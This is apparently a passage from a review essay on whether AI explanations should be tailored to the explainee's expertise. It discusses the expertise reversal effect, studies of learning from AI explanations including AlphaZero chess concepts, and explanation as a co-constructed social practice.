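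Chan and colleagues also measured a possible drawback of personalisation, using summaries that language models wrote from readers' profiles. GPT-5.2 covered 55% of the additional information readers had asked for when it had a profile, compared with 33% when it didn't. But the share of its background claims that an automatic check could verify fell from 64% to 51%. The check used only five short extracts from medical papers per summary, so some of the unverified claims were probably true.

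### The expertise reversal effect

Better evidence that people need different levels comes from research on teaching. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes the expertise reversal effect, in which techniques that help beginners can stop helping people who know more, and can even hold them back. Beginners can hold only a few new things in mind at once, so a worked example saves them effort. Someone who already knows the method still has to read the example and reconcile it with their own way of solving the problem.

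*Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes a typical experiment in which students learned to solve coordinate geometry problems, either by studying worked examples or by practising. Among students who knew little, those who had studied worked examples did significantly better on a later test, but there was no significant difference among students who knew more.

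In this experiment, the worked examples stopped helping but did no harm, so the effect didn't reverse, despite its name. A teacher could still have given the examples to everyone. Different levels become necessary if the extra material makes knowledgeable people do worse, or if the time they spend on it matters.

Some research on AI supports the milder version, in which explanations help experts less. Gaube and colleagues found this pattern among clinicians. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model explained the charts that XAI tools produce, and people who used such tools less frequently tended to report larger gains in understanding. The correlation was weak (−0.23), the gains were only in perceived understanding, and frequent users may have had less room to improve.

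There is less evidence that explanations make experts perform worse. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) cites Paleja and colleagues, who found that experts can perform worse when an AI explains itself. The paper suggests that experienced people quickly work out how to cooperate with the AI, and that explanations then interrupt them. In its own experiment, 38 people, most of them keen gamers, played a cooperative game with an AI partner. Those who received explanations tended to score lower but improve faster than those who didn't, though neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.087 for improvement). The experiment had no group of inexperienced players for comparison.

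These studies mostly compare having an explanation with having none. To show the effect for levels of explanation, researchers would have to find that novices perform better with one level and experts with another. None of the AI explanation studies described here found this in a performance test.

Kalyuga also uses "expertise" to mean knowledge of a particular kind of task, which makes it harder to choose a level of explanation by role. An auditor with 20 years' experience may be a novice with this bank's model, and an applicant who has tried six times may know exactly what its cutoff for approval is.

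### When the explanation changes the explainee

Explanations change what people know, so the right level for someone may change as they read. Two experiments in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), with 221 and 270 people, show that people can learn from an AI's explanations even when nobody sets out to teach them. Participants who received an explanation without a recommendation, and had to reach their own decision, learned significantly more than those who made decisions and received only minimal feedback.

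People can also learn variables that no human had put into words. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, an AI system that had taught itself chess, for concepts that another network could learn from examples and that didn't seem to occur in human games. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that involved these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and then tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions.

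This is some evidence for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hope that people can learn the concepts AI systems use. But only four people took part, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world. A beginner would probably have learned nothing from the same moves, which suggests that what someone can be taught depends heavily on what they already know.

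Teaching people can change which level is right for them. With the loan model, suppose the bank leaves out the exception because the applicant doesn't know the term "capped income". The bank can explain the term in one sentence, and the level that suited the applicant before is then too coarse.

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, think researchers should therefore stop treating the explainee as a fixed set of characteristics. On their account, the explainer and explainee build an explanation together. The explainer keeps checking what the explainee has understood and adjusts their help, while the explainee guides the explainer by asking questions and showing confusion. Even what needs explaining can be a "moving target", because people discover new gaps in their knowledge as they go. This may partly explain why readers did better after questioning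 Chan and colleagues' chatbot, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the summary that followed it.

Rohlfing and colleagues offer a framework rather than experimental results. If they are right, Woodward and Ross's test is harder to apply, because people's questions can change during an explanation. An applicant may begin by asking why the bank refused them, then realise halfway through the answer that they want to know whether borrowing more would be safe.

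Someone who believes in a single right level could accept all this and say that teaching takes people to the same level by different routes, just as physics students can start with Newton and still end up with relativity. To test this, researchers would have to teach people with different starting knowledge until they stop improving, then check whether the same explanation works best for all of them. The grandmaster study comes closest, but it had only four participants, all of whom began as experts.
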